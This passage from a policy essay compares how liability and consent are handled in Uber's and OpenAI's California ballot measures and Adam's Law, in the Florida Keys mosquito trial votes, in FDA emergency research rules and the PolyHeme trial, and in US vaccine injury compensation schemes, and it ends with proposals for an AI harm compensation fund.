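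### Proposition 22 and the Nevada initiative

Uber had already won a ballot campaign in 2020, when it joined Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart in spending $200 million on Proposition 22, which classified their drivers as independent contractors. The campaign was mostly about drivers' pay and benefits, but the measure also affected people whom drivers injure, because a company can often avoid paying for a contractor's negligence when it would have to pay for an employee's. Proposition 22 provides that a driver who meets its conditions is neither an employee nor an agent of the company. Another clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 7459*, prevents people from using a company's safety measures as evidence that a driver is its agent. An injured passenger might otherwise have cited Uber's driver training as evidence that the company controlled the driver.

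Proposition 22 offered some benefits in return, including accident insurance for drivers. Californians passed it comfortably, so Uber can fairly claim public approval for the classification of drivers. It is harder to claim that voters chose to weaken injured passengers' legal position, since few were likely thinking about the law of agency. The measure is also hard to change, because the legislature needs a seven-eighths majority in each house to amend it.

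In Nevada, Uber put $5 million behind an initiative to limit lawyers' contingency fees to 20 percent of a settlement or verdict. The state's supreme court kept it off the ballot, ruling that its language was "misleading and confusing", according to Consumer Watchdog.

California tries to prevent such confusion by having the attorney general describe each measure. Uber called its 2026 proposal the "Protecting Automobile Accident Victims from Attorney Self-Dealing Act", but the official title began "Limits automobile accident victims' recovery of medical expenses". No one outside the company gives chatbot users a comparable description of a liability clause. Klaus and colleagues report that Californians like having initiatives but still complain that they can be too complicated, and believe that special interests have too much influence over them.

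### Two filings and a merger

OpenAI's initiative was a response to a stricter one from Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. In October 2025, Governor Newsom signed SB 243, the state's first law on companion chatbots, but vetoed AB 1064, a tougher bill that the group had written. He wrote in his veto message that the state should not protect children by effectively banning them from using the technology. Common Sense Media then filed an initiative with provisions similar to those of the vetoed bill.

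In December OpenAI filed its own initiative, which largely repeated SB 243. Each initiative provided that if voters approved both, the one with more votes would take effect. OpenAI's measure would have changed little by itself, but it could have cancelled Common Sense's measure by winning more votes. CalMatters reported that critics called the filing manipulative.

On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media replaced both filings with the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense dropped its proposed bans on phones in schools and on minors' use of chatbots capable of sexual conversation. According to a report carried by MEXC, it also dropped a clause that would have let parents and children sue major AI companies, and OpenAI planned to contribute at least $10 million. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense, argued in a statement (Common Sense Media, 2026) that competing measures would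 have confused voters. He promised to pursue "every avenue, from the legislature to the ballot".

### Whether the merged measure limited families' claims

The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* would have required chatbot companies to estimate users' ages, offer parental controls, assess risks to children every year and pay for independent audits. The assessments would have covered "severe harm", defined as "significant physical injury" from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. A company would not have had to assess the risk of its chatbot causing a child psychiatric illness without physical injury.

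In a letter reported in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, the campaign groups California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California argued that this definition would shield companies from liability for damage to children's mental health. They were right about the gap in the definition but overstated its effect. Other parts of the measure required reasonable steps against content that promotes eating disorders and against chatbots that foster emotional dependence. A definition used for a company's risk assessments also would not obviously have limited what a child could recover in an ordinary negligence suit.

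The enforcement section mattered more. Under SB 243, anyone injured by a violation of "this chapter" can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The merged measure would have put its new duties in the same chapter but limited this right to violations of three existing sections. Only the attorney general could have enforced the new duties, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for wilful misconduct or false information. The measure would also have barred people from basing claims under California's unfair competition law on a breach of those duties.

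The measure stated that a child, or a parent acting for a child, could still seek damages for actual harm under any other state law. Adam Raine's parents have brought negligence and defective design claims against OpenAI under such laws, so the measure would not have ended their suit. But the clause covered only people suing as individuals, not as part of a class action, and did not mention parents suing for their own loss after a child's death. Nothing else in the measure clearly barred those claims, though a company's lawyers could have argued that the omissions did. They could also have argued that a family suing for negligence could not use a breach of the new duties as proof of carelessness, because only the attorney general could enforce those duties.

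In March 2026, EPIC, a privacy group, joined a coalition that urged OpenAI to withdraw the measure. EPIC (2026) objected that it "limits families' ability to sue" and that companies responsible for harm should not write the rules. Under the measure's text, families would have kept nearly all their existing claims but gained no right to sue over the new duties. This limit is real but narrower than the criticism suggests. CITED's claim that the measure would exempt AI companies from California's existing consumer protections goes further than the wording supports.

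The limit would have been hard to remove. Legislators could have amended the measure only by a two-thirds vote in each house, and only in ways that furthered its purposes. One of those purposes was enforcement by the attorney general, so a later law giving families a right to sue might have faced a court challenge even if it had enough votes. The measure amended only a statute, though Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote SB 243, objected that it amended the state constitution and would therefore be too hard to revise. As a statute passed by initiative, it would have been easier to change than the constitution but harder to change than an ordinary law.

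Common Sense replied that the measure would be the strongest law of its kind in the country, whether voters or the legislature passed it, but did not directly answer the groups' criticisms. John Bennett of CITED complained that Common Sense had negotiated with OpenAI without the other groups that had been lobbying for stronger laws. He also thought it strange to begin with a compromise, since advocates usually ask for more than they expect to get.

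### What the legislature passed instead

The sponsors never took the measure to the ballot and turned to the legislature instead. On 26 March, Common Sense endorsed new chatbot bills from Padilla and two members of the Assembly, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks. Business groups also preferred this route. The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition that opposed one of the bills, SB 1119, unless legislators amended it. But in its April letter, the Chamber welcomed a debate in the legislature, where "all stakeholders can have a seat at the table", and contrasted this with the ballot proposals (CalChamber 2026). Padilla had made a similar point in January.

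SB 1119 became Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. With OpenAI's support, it passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. Most of its duties begin in July 2027. Companies must assess the risk of physical harm and severe psychological harm to children, and must either determine each user's age or protect every user as if they were a child (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026).

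Adam's Law also gives families a private right to sue, which the merged measure withheld. According to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, families can sue over failures to refer a child to crisis services or notify a parent, over unsafe default settings, and over prohibited outputs such as encouragement of self-harm. The list does not include other duties, such as the audits.

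OpenAI therefore ended up supporting a law that exposes it to more lawsuits than the measure it had promised to fund. The initiative may have helped bring this about by giving legislators a reason to act before November. But they already had the bill Newsom had vetoed as a model, a lawsuit over a teenager's death was pending, and the issue was getting a great deal of public attention, so it is hard to know how much difference the initiative made.

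### Signatures and consent

People who sign a petition agree to put a measure to a vote. They may support the measure, think the public should decide, or just want the signature gatherer to leave them alone. Uber needed 874,641 valid signatures, equal to 3.8 percent of California's approximately 23 million voters. Even if every signer had read and supported the text, they were supporting a limit on lawyers' fees, which SB 623 does not contain.

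A threatened initiative is some evidence of public support, because opponents would not fear a proposal that was certain to lose. Steyer pointed to polls in which large majorities of Californians supported stronger protections for children. But the threat also depends on money. The trial lawyers had to prepare for a $77 million campaign whether or not most voters would have sided with them, and a group of injured pedestrians could not have raised that sum. Predicting that voters would have agreed also does not establish that they consented.

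Elected legislators passed both statutes almost unanimously, and setting liability rules is part of their job, so the lack of a public vote did not make either bargain illegitimate. Uber can truthfully say that California's representatives approved the limits in SB 623, but it would be liability laundering to say that Californians chose those limits at the ballot box or that injured people had agreed to them.

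If the votes had gone ahead, most people voting on Uber's measure would have been deciding about their own future claims as well as other people's, because nearly every Californian could be hurt in a car crash. The OpenAI measure, by contrast, concerned the safety of people under 18, who could not have voted on it.

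## Community consent in the Florida Keys and in emergency medical research

In November 2016, voters in the Florida Keys gave their opinion on a field trial of genetically modified mosquitoes. Since 1996, American hospitals have been able to test emergency treatments on unconscious patients after consulting the public. In both cases, officials consulted a community about a risk without asking anyone to give up a claim for compensation.

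### The mosquito votes

Oxitec, a British biotechnology company, breeds male *Aedes aegypti* mosquitoes. The species spreads Zika and dengue, but only females bite. The males in the 2016 proposal carried a gene that would kill their offspring, so repeated releases should shrink the wild population. Oxitec had reported reductions of 90 percent or more in earlier experiments, according to the O'Neill Institute's *Genetically modified mosquitoes*. KFF Health News explained that Oxitec wanted to run the trial in Key Haven, an island community near Key West, because seawater and a highway isolated the mosquitoes there.

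The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the trial in August 2016. Many residents objected, so the Florida Keys Mosquito Control District, the local public body in charge, held two advisory votes. The question on Key Haven's ballot concerned "an effectiveness trial in Key Haven", and the question for all of Monroe County was similar, according to ContagionLive's *Election Results Show Split on Using GMO-mosquitoes in Florida*. Key Haven voted against the trial and the county voted for it, according to Florida Politics' *Key Haven residents vote against mosquito test*.

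| | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Monroe County | 23,218 (58%) | 16,912 (42%) |
| Key Haven | 224 (35%) | 419 (65%) |

The district's board kept the final decision, though three of its five seats were up for election on the same day, as WLRN (2016) reported. After the votes, the board approved a contract with Oxitec three to two, according to Gov1's *Florida Voters Move GMO Mosquitoes Trial, Zika Solve Forward*. The chairman, Phil Goodman, thought Key Haven's voters had received bad information about safety, but he still expected the board to look for another site.

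Releases began in spring 2021 on Cudjoe Key, Ramrod Key and Vaca Key, but not on Key Haven. By then Oxitec had switched to a strain in which only the female offspring die. The ballot question had not named a strain, so the change did not contradict the vote, but the debate before the vote had been about a different one.

### Whose vote should count

There are good reasons to follow the county. Mosquito-borne disease can spread from one island to the next, and the district serves all of them. If residents of each proposed site could veto the trial, it might never happen, even if nearly everyone wanted it held somewhere.

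But the people who would live with the trial have almost no influence in a county-wide vote. Key Haven cast 643 votes and the county approved the trial by a margin of 6,306, so the result would have been the same even if Key Haven had voted unanimously against it. Its residents would have had the insects around their homes, and no household could have opted out, while a voter in Key Largo, about a hundred miles away, would have learned whether the method worked without being exposed to it. Key Haven would also have been the first place to benefit if the trial succeeded, but its residents were entitled to decide that the benefit was not worth the risk. If Goodman was right that they were misinformed, the district should have informed them better and asked again.

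A sensible division would let the county decide whether to pursue the technology and each host community decide whether to have the trial. The board came fairly close to this by moving the site. Goodman said only two precincts in the county had voted no, so the islands that eventually hosted the releases had probably voted yes. Their votes are weaker evidence of consent than they seem, because someone who supported a trial in Key Haven might not support one near their own home.

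Both votes were about permission, and neither would have released Oxitec from liability, so a resident harmed by the mosquitoes could have sued on the same terms whichever side had won. That makes it easier to accept being outvoted. Local votes in the United States in November 2026 were also about permission, in this case for the siting and construction of data centres.

### Research on patients who cannot consent

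A patient who is unconscious after a car crash cannot agree to join a medical trial, and the treatment may have to start within minutes. Researchers used to enrol such patients and ask for consent later. *Research Without Consent* (Biros, 2003) reports that federal officials told hospitals to stop in August 1993, which shut down most resuscitation research for almost four years. Insisting on consent had also distorted some studies. Pilot work for a trial of cooling after severe head injury excluded many minority patients because their families had no telephone and researchers could not reach them in time.

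The FDA responded in 1996 with a rule known as 21 CFR 50.24. A trial may enrol patients without consent only if a review board, the committee that must approve research on people, finds that it meets several conditions, and a doctor with no part in the trial agrees. The main ones, in eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, are:

1. The patients' lives are in danger, and the available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory.
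2. The patients cannot consent, the treatment has to begin before a legal representative could consent for them, and there is no reasonable way to identify them in advance.
3. The trial could directly benefit the patients who take part, and its risks are reasonable.
4. Researchers could not practicably carry out the trial if they had to obtain consent.

Researchers must also consult representatives of the communities involved, publish the trial's plans, risks and expected benefits before it starts, and publish the results afterwards. An independent committee monitors the data. If there is time, the researchers must try to ask the patient's legal representative for consent or, if they can't reach one, try to give a relative the chance to object. They must tell the patient or family about the trial as soon as they can, and either may end the patient's participation without penalty.

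The FDA's guidance *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research* (2011) deals with something like the Key Haven problem. It distinguishes the community where the research takes place, such as a city, from the community at risk, the people especially likely to be enrolled. A study of seizures, for example, might mostly enrol people with neurological conditions. Researchers have to consult both groups, and telling elected officials is not enough. To identify who is at risk, the guidance suggests reviewing the records of the last 50 to 100 patients with the condition.

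Community consultation is better than a county-wide vote at identifying who would bear the risk, but the people consulted cannot veto a trial. A review board can approve a trial that part of the community opposes, as long as it records its reasons. The FDA states in its guidance that consultation is not the same as community consent, and that a community cannot consent on behalf of its members. An AI developer that held a public meeting and then announced that the city had agreed to its tests would be making a claim that the FDA does not allow hospitals to make.

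The rule does not require researchers to let people opt out in advance, so someone who objects may have no way to stay out of a trial. When critics raised this, the FDA answered in *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II 61 FR 51498* (1996) that doctors routinely treat unconscious people who can neither consent nor object. The comparison is imperfect because an emergency doctor normally chooses the treatment that seems best for the patient, while a randomised trial assigns treatment by chance.

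The Indian Health Service, which provides health care to Native Americans, objected that some communities distrust research and would refuse more often if asked, so a trial without consent would enrol more people against their will in those places. The FDA agreed that it was unethical to waive consent on the grounds that people would refuse, and it relied on consultation to reveal such opposition, which only works if people attend.

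### The ban on releases

Another rule, 21 CFR 50.20, bars researchers from making patients give up negligence claims to join a trial. It bans any consent wording by which patients "waive or appear to waive" their legal rights, or that releases or appears to release the researchers, the sponsor or the hospital from liability for negligence (eCFR's *Informed Consent of Human Subjects*).

Because of the word "appear," a clause in a research consent form would break the rule even if it only looked like a release. By contrast, a chatbot company's unenforceable liability cap can still deter injured users from making claims.

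Unconscious patients sign nothing when they enter a trial, and the form that they or their relatives receive later cannot contain a release from liability. Some commenters on the 1996 rule asked the FDA to override state law, partly to limit the liability of hospitals, researchers and sponsors if a patient did badly or sued over the lack of consent. The FDA refused because this would have stopped states from giving patients additional protection.

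The ban preserves a patient's claim but does not guarantee compensation. Researchers have to tell patients whether compensation is available for injuries, but they don't have to offer any. HHS's *Exculpatory Language in Informed Consent Documents* (1996), a letter from the federal health department, gives examples of what a consent form may contain. The form cannot have a patient waive any possibility of compensation, but a hospital can state in it that it is unable to offer any. A patient injured in a trial where no one was negligent may therefore get nothing.

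### The PolyHeme trial

PolyHeme was a blood substitute that Northfield Laboratories, an Illinois company, made from expired human blood. It carried oxygen and was compatible with every blood type, so ambulances could have used it for patients who were bleeding to death. Ambulances generally carried only salt solution, which replaces lost fluid but does not carry oxygen.

Moore, Moore and colleagues describe the main trial in *Human Polymerized Hemoglobin for the Treatment of Hemorrhagic Shock*. It enrolled 714 badly injured patients at 29 urban trauma centres. Ambulance crews gave each patient either PolyHeme or salt solution, chosen at random. At the hospital, patients in the salt solution group received blood. Patients in the PolyHeme group stayed on PolyHeme, up to six units over the first 12 hours, before they received blood.

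| | PolyHeme | Salt solution, then blood |
|---|---|---|
| Died within 30 days | 13.4% | 9.6% |
| Died within 30 days, counting only patients treated according to the plan | 11.1% | 9.3% |
| Had a serious adverse event | 40% | 35% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a meaningful increase in deaths. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95 percent range is roughly from one fewer death per hundred patients on PolyHeme to eight or nine more. Moore and colleagues concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks where blood was needed but unavailable. However, PolyHeme had missed the trial's target for showing that it was not materially worse on deaths, and the FDA refused to approve it in May 2009, according to the review *Hemoglobin-Based Oxygen Carriers* (2023).

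Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson, three specialists in research ethics, made the main ethical objection in an open letter to review boards while the trial was still running. Grassley (2006) sent the letter to the FDA as chairman of the Senate Finance Committee. The three supported research without consent in principle and accepted the ambulance stage, because crews had no satisfactory treatment to offer. They objected to the hospital stage, where blood, the standard treatment, was available but the trial withheld it from patients who had never agreed to take part. They thought comparing PolyHeme with blood was scientifically reasonable, as long as the patients consented. Northfield's chief executive disagreed.

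This objection seems right. Half the patients reached hospital within 26 minutes, so most of the 12 hours without blood passed in hospitals that had plenty of it. A second review, *Hemoglobin-based oxygen carrier*, reports that patients in the PolyHeme group waited an average of 14.1 hours for a transfusion, compared with 1.5 hours in the other group.

Kipnis and colleagues suspected that the long delay was meant to imitate battlefield conditions. If so, injured civilians in American cities were going without blood so that researchers could learn how to treat soldiers. The risks and benefits would then have fallen on different people, as they might have in the Keys.

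### Blue bracelets

People who did not want to be in the PolyHeme trial could wear a light-blue bracelet reading "I decline the Northfield PolyHeme Study". To opt out this way, they had to hear about the trial, get a bracelet and keep it on, since they could not know when they would be in a crash. At Duke University Hospital, they had to write to a doctor to request the bracelet (Duke Health's *PolyHeme Trial to Begin Monday at Duke University Hospital*).

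A researcher told CBS News that only a few people asked for one. Duke reported that most people who came to its public meetings approved of the trial. Loyola University's hospital system in Chicago made an extensive effort to reach people, but its meetings drew an average of zero to five, according to an earlier letter by Grassley (2006). Researchers in Oregon suspended their part in the trial because too few people had attended for them to get local approval. The trial also ran in 18 states, so it could enrol a driver who was only passing through and had no reason to follow the local news.

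The small number of requests is therefore poor evidence that people agreed. People don't ask for a bracelet if they have never heard of the trial, or if they have heard of it but don't expect to be badly injured. Wearing a bracelet also doesn't guarantee exclusion from a trial. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Opt Out of Trauma Research*, which offered bracelets for later trials, warned that wearers might still be enrolled in an emergency, in which case researchers would not use their information.

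The weakness of the opt-out would have mattered much more if, under federal rules, patients who wore no opt-out wristband had waived their right to sue. A family could then have lost its claim over a death because the patient missed a meeting in Chicago that almost nobody attended. The rules included no such waiver, so patients who had never heard of PolyHeme kept the same right to sue as anyone else.

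That right was worth little if the defendant could not pay. Northfield filed for bankruptcy after the FDA rejected PolyHeme, and people with claims against a bankrupt company often recover little. They could still have sued a negligent hospital. The emergency research rule does not make sponsors carry insurance, which Seattle requires of companies testing automated cars. The rule should require it, because small companies with a single product are the sponsors most likely to fail if a trial goes badly.

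### Whether liability keeps sponsors away

Emergency research shows that an activity can go ahead with the public's involvement while everyone keeps their right to sue. But sponsors who remain liable could decide not to run trials, and patients could die for lack of treatments that work. In a later trial under the same rule, helicopter crews gave injured patients plasma, the liquid part of blood, on the way to hospital. *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey* cites the result, which was mortality 9.8 percentage points lower than with standard care. Without that trial, doctors would have had much less reason to offer a treatment that might save about one in ten such patients.

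Sponsors have not used the rule much. MDedge reported that in roughly its first decade the FDA received 56 requests to run trials under it, and 21 studies had finished, were under way or were about to start. Biros attributes the low use partly to review boards' fear of legal consequences, so the worry has some basis, but also to the extra paperwork, time and expense of complying with the rule. Some of the 35 other requests may have failed because the trials were badly designed or did not qualify. These figures cannot show how many more trials sponsors would have run if they had been immune from suits.

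Research stopped when officials withdrew permission to enrol patients without consent, and it resumed, slowly, after the FDA restored permission in 1996 and left liability in place. Northfield went ahead with a trial in which some patients were certain to die of their injuries. Twenty-nine trauma centres took part, even though Kipnis and colleagues warned that lawyers would look closely at deaths in hospitals that were withholding blood. The US military paid for the plasma trial, which suggests that public money can support useful research when private sponsors hesitate.

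AI developers could fairly reply that their exposure is much larger, since a popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, whereas the PolyHeme trial enrolled 714 people and had a monitoring committee that could have recommended stopping it. But a developer could limit the possible claims in much the same way by first releasing a new agent to a few thousand people and having someone independent monitor the results. This would also give an insurer some data for setting a price.

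## Vaccine injury compensation and proposals to copy it for AI

Sponsors of emergency research stay liable for negligence but do not have to compensate people they injure without negligence. In 1986, Congress did nearly the opposite for vaccines by restricting suits against manufacturers and setting up a fund that pays injured people without proof of fault. Some writers on liability want a similar fund for harm caused by AI.

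### From swine flu to the 1986 Act

In 1976, after swine flu broke out among soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, and the manufacturers would not supply the vaccine without insurance. President Ford then signed a law that made the federal government the only defendant in suits over the vaccine, as *Tort Immunity Waiver for Vaccine Injuries* (2025) recounts.

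More than 40 million people had the injection before officials halted the programme that December. The pandemic never arrived, but some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. The consent form they had signed did not mention it. By signing, they agreed to the injection but did not give up any legal claims, and thousands of people sought compensation from the government. In 1978 the government agreed to pay people whose Guillain-Barré syndrome came from the vaccine without making them prove negligence.

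The next crisis involved DTP, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which parents blamed for seizures and brain damage. The Supreme Court later counted nine product liability suits against DTP manufacturers between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated that it could owe 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine in damages. Prices rose sharply, according to *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*, a defence of the 1986 scheme by the centre-right think tank American Action Forum.

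Later genetic research suggested that some of the children had a form of epilepsy that would have appeared anyway. Lawsuits can therefore threaten the supply of a useful product even when it did not cause the injuries. But families also had a grievance, because most of those who sued lost. In CIDRAP's *It’s time to fix vaccine injury compensation*, law professor Dorit Reiss describes the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 as a compromise that gave manufacturers limited protection and claimants an easier way to get paid.

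### How a claim works

Suppose a 45-year-old develops Guillain-Barré syndrome ten days after a flu vaccination. The patient files a petition in the US Court of Federal Claims, usually within three years of the first symptom. The defendant is the secretary of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The patient cannot sue the manufacturer, or whoever gave the injection, for more than $1,000 without first going through this process.

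The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) describes the next steps. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the part of HHS that runs the programme, reviews the patient's medical records, and government lawyers state whether they contest the claim. A special master, one of at most eight court officers who work much like judges, then decides it.

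The special master consults the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists the recognised injuries for each vaccine and the period in which symptoms must begin. For Guillain-Barré syndrome after a seasonal flu vaccine, that period is 3 to 42 days. The law therefore presumes that the vaccine caused this patient's illness unless the government proves another cause. If the symptoms had begun on day 60, the patient would have had to show a plausible medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) points out that this is still easier than winning a lawsuit, where the patient would also have to show that someone was at fault.

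Suppose the patient needs $400,000 of treatment and loses $200,000 in earnings, and a jury would award $1 million for pain and suffering. The programme covers the treatment and lost earnings in full but pays at most $250,000 for pain and suffering, so the award is $850,000. It never pays punitive damages. It pays the patient's lawyer separately, usually even if the claim fails, as long as the lawyer brought it in good faith and with a reasonable basis.

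The patient can accept the award and give up the right to sue over the injury, or reject it and go to court. A jury award of $1.6 million would leave about $1.07 million after a lawyer took a third. Even ignoring delay and other costs, the patient would need an 80 percent chance of winning for the lawsuit to be worth more on average than accepting, and few injury claims are that strong.

The award limits are hardest on families who lose someone. If a vaccine kills someone, their estate receives $250,000. Congress has not raised that amount or the limit for pain and suffering since 1986, although prices have roughly tripled.

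A tax on vaccines pays for the awards. According to HRSA (2025), the rate is 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, which is 75 cents for a flu vaccine and $2.25 for the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Manufacturers pay the tax and can add it to their prices, so in effect everyone who gets a vaccine helps insure the few people it injures.

Petitioners can also withdraw and sue if they have no decision after 240 days. Hundreds of people have sued Merck over Gardasil, its vaccine against human papillomavirus, and one lawyer had filed and then withdrawn about 320 petitions. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that people can join that litigation only if they first petitioned on time.

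### *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*

A 2011 Supreme Court decision made the right to reject an award less useful than it seems. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures after a DTP vaccination in 1992, when she was six months old. Her parents filed a petition in 1995, a month after new regulations had removed her type of seizure disorder from the table for that vaccine. A special master denied the claim. Her parents rejected the judgment and sued Wyeth, which had taken over the business of the vaccine's maker, Lederle. They argued that Lederle should have developed a safer design.

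In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*, the Court held by six votes to two that the Act bars every claim that a vaccine's design was defective. The Act excludes damages for side effects that were "unavoidable" even though the manufacturer had prepared the vaccine properly and provided proper warnings. The majority read this to cover any side effect of the existing design, even if a different design could have prevented it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, objected that this left nobody to ensure that manufacturers took account of scientific advances. The majority thought that federal regulators and the compensation programme would put enough pressure on manufacturers.

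An injured person can still sue over a contaminated batch, an inadequate warning or the fraudulent withholding of safety information. But the Act generally presumes that a warning was adequate if it met federal requirements, and a manufacturer is not liable merely because it did not warn the patient directly.

A rule like the one in *Bruesewitz* would be a large concession to AI developers. Adam Raine's parents, Megan Garcia and the victims of the Key Largo crash all brought design claims, which such a rule would have barred without a court considering their evidence.

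The case also shows that compensation can become harder to get while the manufacturer keeps the same protection from liability. After regulators removed Hannah's disorder from the table, her parents lost the presumption of causation and had to prove that the vaccine had caused it, but Wyeth kept its full protection.

### The PREP Act programme

Congress created a much less generous arrangement in the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005, which Senator Edward Kennedy called "a bag of coal to everyday Americans". By declaring an emergency, the HHS secretary can protect companies from most lawsuits over the vaccines, drugs and devices they make, distribute or administer in response. An injured person can sue only over wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and must prove it by clear and convincing evidence.

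Injured people can apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which also handles claims over COVID-19 vaccines. It pays death benefits, as well as medical bills and lost income that nobody else has covered. The table compares it with the 1986 programme, using figures from HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026) and *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026).

| | 1986 Act | PREP Act |
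|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | Three years from the first symptom | One year from receiving the product |
| Proof of causation | More likely than not, or presumed from a table | "Compelling, reliable, valid" medical and scientific evidence, or presumed from a table |
| Who decides | A special master, with appeals to two courts | HRSA, with no appeal to a court |
| Lawyers' fees | The fund usually pays | The claimant pays |
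| Pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | Nothing |
| Claims filed | 30,096 by August 2026 | 14,760 by June 2026 |
| Claims decided | 26,670 | 8,004 |
| Claims found eligible | 13,310 (50%) | 149 (2%) |
| Waiting time | Two to three years on average | No published average; 6,756 claims pending |

The 2 percent figure does not show how many of the failed PREP Act claims were genuine. About 73 percent of the denials were for missing medical records or a missed deadline, so HRSA never decided whether the product had caused those injuries. Of the 14,152 claims over COVID-19 products, 60 had led to a payment by June 2026. Many of the people still waiting have probably waited for years, since most vaccinated Americans got their first COVID-19 dose in 2021.

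Claimants in the older programme now win more often than its 50 percent rate, which includes thousands of petitions, many of them about autism, that the special masters dismissed around 2011 and 2012. In the 2025 fiscal year, 1,049 of 1,307 decisions favoured the petitioner. An award does not always mean that the vaccine caused the injury, because about 60 percent of awards come from settlements in which HHS had not concluded that it did. Serious injuries are rare, and the programme has compensated about one person for every million doses distributed since 2006.

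The programme is slow and expensive to run. Congress wanted special masters to decide claims within 240 days, but in September 2025 the masters had more than 3,400 petitions pending, or about 425 each. In that fiscal year the fund paid petitioners $142.9 million, an average of roughly $138,000 per award. It paid another $63.8 million, about 31% of the total, for lawyers' fees and costs.

### Who controls the injury table

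The HHS secretary can add injuries to the table or remove them by regulation. HHS added shoulder injuries in 2017, issued a rule in January 2021 to remove them, and later withdrew that rule. The current secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., founded an anti-vaccine group before taking office.

Campaigners have asked HHS to expand the table to more than 300 conditions. If HHS presumed that vaccines cause illnesses with no established link to them, the fund would pay many people whom vaccines had not harmed, and Congress might have to raise the tax. In January 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped recommending several vaccines for all children, including those for flu and rotavirus. A federal court blocked key parts of the change in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*. A vaccine generally has to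 be on the CDC's routine list for children or pregnant women to enter the compensation programme.

In October, HHS (2026) announced measures to identify and investigate vaccine injuries, including a government clinic for patients who report them. HHS also planned to propose in November 2026 a table of COVID-19 injuries for the PREP Act programme, according to CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program*. The table would make it easier for people with a listed injury to prove causation, but it would not by itself help those who missed the one-year deadline.

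A bipartisan bill from Representatives Lloyd Doggett and Lloyd Smucker addresses both programmes' faults more directly. It would add special masters, raise the $250,000 limits, extend the three-year deadline to five years and move COVID-19 claims to the 1986 programme. Reiss supports the bill but notes that Congress has let earlier fixes lapse.

An AI fund would need protection from political pressure. An official who distrusted AI could add injuries to the list of covered injuries on little evidence, and one who wanted to please developers could shorten the list without reducing the developers' immunity.

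### School requirements and information sheets

American states generally require certain vaccines for school, though most allow non-medical exemptions. A parent without an exemption may have to teach the child at home, so agreeing to the vaccine is not an entirely free choice. The 1986 Act requires doctors and nurses to provide an information sheet before each dose, which describes the vaccine's benefits and risks and mentions the compensation programme. The Act itself limits the right to sue, and the sheet contains no waiver of legal claims.

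*Tort Immunity Waiver for Vaccine Injuries* presents the health law scholar Michelle Mello's argument that weak consent is a reason to compensate people injured by vaccines. In her view, if the state pressures someone into taking a small risk, it owes them compensation if they are harmed. The same applies when the state requires a new vaccine before anyone has enough information for informed consent. Mello also argues that people who escape injury free-ride on those who are injured, because vaccination protects the whole community by slowing the spread of disease.

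The argument from coercion covers only some claims. According to Pearlman (2025), in *Report from the Department of Justice*, adults accounted for about 94 percent of petitions filed between June 2024 and November 2025. School rules did not force them to get vaccinated, though some, such as hospital staff, may have needed a vaccine to keep their jobs. Mello's point about free-riding applies to both adults and children.

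Experience with COVID-19 vaccines suggests that the fund does more than consent to justify the liability shield. People vaccinated under an emergency authorisation got a fact sheet saying they could refuse. Some employers left them little choice, but their consent was not obviously worse than that of a parent who must vaccinate a child by a school deadline. Yet the PREP Act shield is much harder to defend, because the people who lost their right to sue got so little compensation in return. A shield with no fund would be even harder to defend, and even the federal limit on nuclear operators' liability comes with money for victims.

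The best consent in the vaccine system comes after the injury, when petitioners accept an award. By then they know how badly they are hurt and exactly how much money they will get for giving up their claim, and they often have a lawyer. Their acceptance is a far better release than a click on a chatbot's terms. That consent is somewhat weaker since *Bruesewitz*, because petitioners who refuse an award can no longer sue over a vaccine's design.

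The fund is therefore most of the justification for the 1986 shield, provided that its payments are reasonable compared with the legal rights people lose. For many injuries they are, because claimants exchange a doubtful lawsuit for a likely payment. The justification is weaker for deaths, where $250,000 may be a small fraction of what a jury would award.

### Three proposals for AI

Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, proposes a publicly funded scheme to compensate people harmed in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision with some rules temporarily relaxed. Companies in these trials usually remain liable, but Tran argues that victims may struggle to show which part of an opaque system failed and who was responsible. A no-fault fund would compensate them without requiring that proof. It would let small companies, particularly in poorer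 countries, take part without risking financial ruin, and it might increase public trust. Tran also argues that a state that designs and supervises a trial helps create the risk, so it should help pay for the harm.

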